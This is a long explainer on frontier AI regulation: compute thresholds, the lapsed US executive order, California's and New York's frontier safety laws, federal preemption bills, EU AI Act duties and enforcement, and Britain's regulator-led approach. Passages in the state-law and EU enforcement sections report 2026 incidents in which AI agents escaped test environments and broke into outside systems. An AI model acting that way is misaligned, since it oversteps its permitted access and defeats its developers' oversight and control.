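| Limit for biological models in the 2023 order | 10²³ |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
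| Limit in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| General limit in the 2023 order | 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

At full speed, a cluster at the American reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the American threshold for models of 10²⁶ operations. It would pass the EU's threshold in 28 hours. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% of full speed, the cluster would need 29 days to reach the American threshold for models.

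In 2023 a cluster of this size would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard chip for training, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each. xAI built one in 2024. A developer could have trained a model large enough to require reporting with far fewer chips. With 20,000 running at 40% of full speed, training would have taken about 145 days. The developer would have had to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the order needed both thresholds.

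### The case for compute as a trigger

A reporting duty has to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Developers can state their planned compute at that point because they have to book and pay for the chips.

Others can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company records how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and a regulator can compare those records with the developer's report. A dispute over whether a model is "highly capable" would be much harder to settle. A high compute threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups from reporting.

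Outsiders have a harder time calculating a model's training compute, since many leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute of well-known models from public information, such as the number of chips a company bought. It estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order's limit was around five times the compute of the best-known model of 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI knew of more than 30 models above 10²⁵, but far fewer above 10²⁶. One of the first to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

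The order therefore targeted the next generation of models, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended. In practice, its general threshold mainly required developers to report their plans. The lower threshold for biology covered finished models sooner. In June 2024, the American start-up EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10²⁴ operations to train its protein model ESM3, ten times that threshold.

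### Where compute misleads

A fixed limit goes out of date as algorithms improve, possibly faster than in the Kestrel example, where the compute needed for a given ability halved every year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that pace has held since October 2023, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations then would take about 4 × 10²⁴ now, which is below both the EU and American limits. Even with a halving time of 14 months, it would take only about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

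The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the best-known example. Its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the rule counts just those. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the order's limit. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day the order ended. The order would not have bound a Chinese company, but an American developer could have built the same model without reporting anything.

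Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a much smaller "student", which can pick up much of the teacher's ability. The student's compute total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. The developer of a large teacher would still have to report it, but another company that trained a student on answers collected through an ordinary customer account might have nothing to report.

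Some of the compute that makes a model capable is now used after training, when people run the model. A reasoning model may write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10¹⁷ operations on a single question. That is a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't count towards any limit on training compute, but it can let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

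A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. Such a threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady but miss small models that become dangerous through better methods.

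Neither raising nor lowering the limit fixes all these faults, because raising it exempts ageing models that have become ordinary, while lowering it covers efficient new ones. The *FRONTIER Act*, the House bill introduced in July 2026, would let officials only raise its limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions a power to increase the compute threshold, but none to reduce it. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted a limit that falls as methods improve. The bill's approach protects smaller companies but leaves out efficient new models that fall below the limit, the problem that worries safety researchers most.

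A compute threshold is much better suited to a reporting duty than to a licence. If a harmless model falls under a reporting duty, its developer loses some staff time, whereas a licensing system might delay a useful product by months. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, so governments need a second trigger based on test results. The most sensible approach is to use compute to identify which developers must report to the government, and then use test results to decide what happens next.

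### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. At the end of January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report information, including their safety test results. The Act treats these reports as confidential, so the public did not learn what the companies had disclosed or whether officials had found anything alarming.

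Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for controlling exports, did not propose a permanent rule until 11 September 2024, when it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have added AI to the bureau's regular surveys of industry. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions. The proposal narrowed the duty slightly by raising the minimum network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

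Covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This requirement is useful because a company's silence can otherwise mean either that it has no large model or that it has ignored the rule.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected to using compute thresholds. The bureau had not issued a final rule when the government changed.

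President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the revocation among the "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" and notes that some tasks in Trump's own order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. The main difference is that developers can now decline. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a president could demand the reports again without asking Congress. But how quickly the duty disappeared is a good argument for putting the next one in a statute.

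### California and New York

State legislators filled part of the gap, and the first two states to act kept Biden's threshold of 10²⁶. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier safety law. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

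The amendments copied much of California's text, so the two laws now differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and administration:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
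| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that builds on someone else's model must add the earlier compute to its own, which prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training in stages. The law does not mention distillation. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the distilled models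 cost more than $5 million to train, but amendments removed this provision. The amendments also removed a condition that a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes as part of the original bill.

Both laws require a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the kind of safety policy that companies had promised in Seoul. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside testers. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A frontier developer with less revenue publishes a shorter report about the model's uses and restrictions.

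Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that they use internally. This is the closest remaining equivalent to section 4.2, since officials can learn about a model from it before release. It is narrower in one respect, because Biden's order required companies to disclose plans to train a model, while this summary can wait until the model is in use.

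The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Under both laws, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have no duty to tell either state. A developer also would not have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, unless the damage reached the catastrophic level or the model had deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk. Reports of near misses are often the most useful, which is why aviation authorities collect them, but these laws don't require most of them.

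California's legislators narrowed the definition deliberately. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the changes to the bill, including limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and reducing a maximum penalty of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York also cut its penalties, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Google or Microsoft it is negligible.

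The size of a penalty may matter less than what triggers it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. California's attorney general can also seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Safety policies that were once voluntary are therefore partly enforceable. Because companies still write these policies themselves, a cautious lawyer might advise making them vaguer.

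New York added a registration requirement that California lacks. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of who owns it and whom officials can contact. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The system is registration rather than licensing, and it is a small state version of the national registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had proposed, though it lists developers instead of models.

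Both states can change the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the definition of a frontier model, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour a compute threshold over tests of a model's ability. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

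### The federal effort to override state laws

Companies complain that 50 states could write 50 different rules, and the Trump administration agrees. Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. According to the order, state laws sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. Trump directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

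An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this point against each of the administration's moves. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks that authority. Butler is right that none of these documents is a statute, and by the end of November none had repealed a state law.

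Lawsuits can put pressure on a state. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to the public. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the original law after businesses complained.

The more serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act comes from Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties on transparency and incident reporting with a three-year bar on certain state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.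 Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July the two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a separate bill drawn from that draft. Its override is narrower, in that states could not impose new transparency, auditing or reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks, but could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315.

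In exchange, the bill would impose stronger duties than the states do. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to its summary, the theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if no one is hurt. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 under a final one. If passed in this form, the bill would probably protect the public better than the two state laws together. The danger is that Congress keeps the override but weakens the rest of the bill.

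Congress has done neither so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had come out of committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The Senate draft that would have overridden state laws stalled the same month. After the Democrats won the House in November, Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and any state law that protects people more would survive.

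Someone would then have to decide which law protects people more. The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act is much stricter than California's 15 days, but both states leave out incidents that the federal bill would include. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the RAISE Act might fail as a whole even if some of its clauses passed. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress convenes.

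## The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has had a law on frontier models since 2024, while the US Congress has still not passed one. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them, and it adds safety duties for the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine companies that break these rules. None of the rules appeared in the Commission's original 2021 draft, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation.

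### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to how people use it. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. Most other uses would have faced few rules or none. This approach suits a program with one purpose, but a model like GPT-4 can both screen job applicants and write poems, and its developer may not know what customers use it for.

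An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. It left the Commission to work out the details later.

Parliament went much further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models, regardless of a model's size or whether its weights were open. Developers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and reduce them with help from independent experts. They would also have to check their training data, test the model throughout development, register it in an EU database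 and give instructions to companies that built products on it. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The main argument for putting duties on developers of general-purpose models was that some faults can only be fixed by the developer. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law bound only the start-up, the start-up would be responsible for faults that only OpenAI could correct, and the same fault could appear in thousands of other products. This is a good reason to put duties on developers, but a weaker reason to require the same risk assessment for a university's small model as for GPT-4, which Parliament's text did.

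Large developers had lobbied against placing the strictest duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials in Brussels a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used models in those ways. On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. He dropped the threat two days later. At the end of June more than 150 executives, including some from Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that Parliament's version of the AI Act would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe.

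By late October the negotiators were close to a compromise that put strict duties on only the most powerful models, but then France, Germany and Italy objected. Parliament's officials cut a meeting short on 10 November because there was nothing left to discuss. About a week later, the three governments circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under this proposal, developers would publish model cards, which are short documents on a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies would face no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

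The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself, and that untested rules could hold back European developers just as they began to compete. They wanted to protect two companies in particular, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then advising Mistral and held a stake in it. He campaigned against strict rules for models.

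The objection about cost was fair against Parliament's June text but much weaker against the October compromise, which already spared smaller models. The argument about applications also fails for misuse by criminals, because no sector regulator supervises them, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that July. The case for a European champion weakened in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also taking a small stake in the company. Some members of Parliament felt that France had misled them.

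The final talks began on 6 December 2023 and ended late on 8 December, with the formal announcement on the 9th. Negotiators kept the two levels of duties and adopted the idea of codes, but backed the codes with legal duties and fines.

| | Parliament, June | France, Germany and Italy, November | Agreement, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Reduce risks, test, document and register every model | Publish model cards | Document every model; test and reduce risks for the most capable |
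| Role of codes | Minor | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with the law |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). Until then, a developer can offer a model like Llama 3.1 without meeting those duties.

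### Duties at two levels

The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market its "provider". Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, sets out most of the duties below:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | All providers, except of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | All providers, with the same exception |
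| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All providers |
| Evaluate the model, including by red-teaming | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Track and report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | Providers of models with systemic risk |

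The first four duties mostly help people outside the developer do their jobs. The recruitment start-up learns what the model is suited for, and a newspaper can check whether a developer is likely to have trained on its articles. The open-source exception makes sense for documentation, because anyone can examine a model whose weights and design are public. It does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, because people can learn little about a model's training data from its weights.

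A systemic risk arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could cause serious, widespread harm, for example to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue to the Commission that it poses no such risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list if it is just as capable. This power partly addresses the objection that a fixed threshold misses efficient new models.

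Kestrel, the model in the licensing example, would be well above the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross it, which could be before training began. The developer would then have to test the model, reduce the risks and secure the weights. It would not need permission to release Kestrel, but the Act gives the Commission powers to intervene if the developer makes the wrong decision.

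### The code of practice

The Act leaves many of its requirements vague. For instance, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't define the term. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted with input from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, which came out more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

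Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to look at four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. The company follows roughly these steps:

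1. It writes a safety framework and decides in advance, in measurable terms, how much of each risk it would accept.
2. It works out how each danger could come about, and tests the model for it. Independent outside evaluators normally take part.
3. It compares the results with its own limits. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and tests again, and it goes ahead only when every risk is acceptable.
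4. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying the decision.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the weights.

The third step ties release to test results, which the White House commitments did not do. The fifth covers stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt, unlike the laws in California and New York. But companies still set their own limits. They can also skip outside evaluators if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, which is a plausible claim because the profession is so small. Companies publish only summaries, and only when the risk makes it necessary, so the public sees little of this.

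Signing the code is voluntary and does not change a company's legal duties, but it makes dealing with the regulator easier. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission also has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

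Signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement, however. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" with the Act, so the Commission could in theory find that a company followed the code and still broke the law. Such a finding would embarrass the Commission, which approved the code, and officials are more likely to find that a signatory did not keep its commitments.

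About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies that France and Germany had wanted to shield from binding rules, also signed. However, Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders that July in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek didn't sign either.

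Meta and the Chinese companies release, or have released, many of their main models with open weights. The code fits such models least well, because it is difficult for a developer to monitor a model after release when it does not run the model itself. That may explain some of the companies' reluctance, but even if they refuse the code, the Act's own duty to reduce systemic risk raises the same problem.

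### How the Commission can enforce the rules

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. This weakness became apparent in spring 2026, when the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. A Commission spokesperson replied that the AI Office would get access to Mythos, if it needed to, once its enforcement powers began. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June.

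The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They normally escalate in this order:

1. The Commission requests documents and information, such as test results or the training summary.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It first consults a board of representatives from the member states. The developer has to provide access, which can include the source code.
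3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties or, after an evaluation has raised a serious concern, to reduce a systemic risk.
4. It can ask the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can impose a fine.

The European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lets the Commission request measures from a provider, which can be fined if it fails to comply. Officials can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

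A fine does not have to wait until the other steps are over. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can follow from breaking the Act's rules, from ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, from failing to carry out a measure, or from denying access for an evaluation. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has no such limit.)

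Suppose that Kestrel's developer had a worldwide turnover of €12 billion last year, of which €2 billion came from the EU. The maximum fine would be 3% of worldwide turnover, or €360 million, because that is more than €15 million. This equals 18% of the company's EU turnover. For a start-up with a worldwide turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, and the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover this represents.

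These are maximum fines. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximums are far larger than the penalties in California and New York. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

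Losing access to the EU market could hurt a large developer more than a fine. If the Commission made Kestrel's developer withdraw from the EU entirely, the company would lose €2 billion a year, over five times the largest fine. But every European business that depends on the model would lose it too, so the threat is harder to carry out the more successful the model is.

### The AI Office's staff and the 2026 amendments

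A single European regulator has an advantage over the EU's data protection system, in which 27 countries enforce the law at different speeds, but much depends on one small team. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the EU's enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have 74 people, less than half of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

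The AI Office can consult its scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Part-time advisers can help judge a test but can't run a long investigation. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them was Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

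On 8 July 2026 the European Union expanded the AI Office's tasks by amending the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The office became the only supervisor for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendment also calls on the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but does not change the EU's budget.

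The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. As a result, the duties on models, which France, Germany and Italy resisted, are in force before most of the rules on applications, which they preferred. This is close to the reverse of what the Commission planned in 2021.

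### The first inquiries

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August 2026, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It asked how companies secure their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release. Christoph had argued in May for writing to every signatory of the code early, saying this would make such requests routine and expose gaps before companies got used to them.

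A narrower inquiry then covered the incidents that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

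On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

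The hardest legal question is whether the Act applies to a test at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the exclusion appears twice, in the Act's scope and in its definition of a general-purpose model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market. On this view, an unreleased model is not yet a product, so the Commission cannot regulate it.

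The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The text gives this reading some support, because the duty in the European Union's *Article 55* covers systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if development were always exempt. An earlier set of answers, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also cites a passage in the Act's preamble under which some models that a company uses only internally can be exempt from the duties, but models with systemic risk cannot.

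The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. That exception is meant for trials planned to collect data, so it is a poor fit for these accidental escapes, even when an agent breaks into a real company's servers.

The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that were already on sale. One of the OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship, which developers were comparing with its rivals on a public leaderboard that same month. If Sol was available in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI can hardly claim an exemption for unreleased models. For models that were unreleased, the law's wording favors the companies, but it would be odd for the law to require developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model and yet exempt the tests in which they have actually lost control.

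The timing of the incidents under inquiry may also make fines harder to impose. They happened before 2 August 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine. A company could argue that the Commission cannot use that power for earlier conduct. A failure to assess risks would be easier to punish if it continued after that date.

According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. This possible breach is easier to establish than an inadequate risk assessment, which is a matter of judgement, because it depends only on whether the report was filed. Benifei complained that Brussels learned of the later Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog".

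Only the Court of Justice can settle what the exemption covers, and a case there could take years. The Commission could get results sooner by accepting binding promises from the two companies. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators might, for example, restrict a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problems. A settlement on those terms could prevent another escape at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the next developer could still argue that its tests are outside the Commission's authority.

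## Existing regulators and existing law

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, but European officials could act against AI companies long before that. Data protection law applied to ChatGPT from the day it launched, and in March 2023 an Italian regulator used it to force the chatbot offline in Italy. Laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products also have no exception for AI. A government can therefore have its existing regulators apply existing law, each in its own field, instead of creating a licensing agency or passing a new statute. Britain adopted this approach as national policy in the same week as the Italian order, and four American agencies announced something similar a month later.

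### The British white paper

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper of 29 March, asks regulators to apply five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
- Organisations should be suitably open about how they use AI and able to explain what it does.
- Systems should treat people fairly.
- Someone should be answerable for each system.
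- People should be able to challenge an AI system's decision and have a mistake put right.

The Financial Conduct Authority would work out what these principles mean for banks, and the medicines regulator would do the same for AI in medicine. Neither would have a legal duty to do so at first. The government expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to require regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it would not introduce this duty if the system worked well without it.

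Britain would not create a new AI regulator. A central team inside government would monitor how the framework was working, track risks across the economy and look out for new ones. It would also help companies try out products under regulators' supervision, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

Ministers argued that the risk of AI depends on how people use it. A chatbot can do much less damage summarising a long article than giving medical advice, and a health regulator understands medical advice better than a general AI agency would. They also feared that "rushing to legislate too early" would burden businesses with rules that soon went out of date.

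This argument is sound for most AI products, but not for criminal misuse of frontier models. The government itself reported that companies found the existing patchwork of laws confusing, and the principles were a weak remedy. Two regulators can interpret "fairness" differently, and non-binding principles give neither a reason to change its interpretation.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

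In *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined whether the plan's principles would cover the whole economy, whether regulators had the powers and money to apply them, and whether they would act soon enough.

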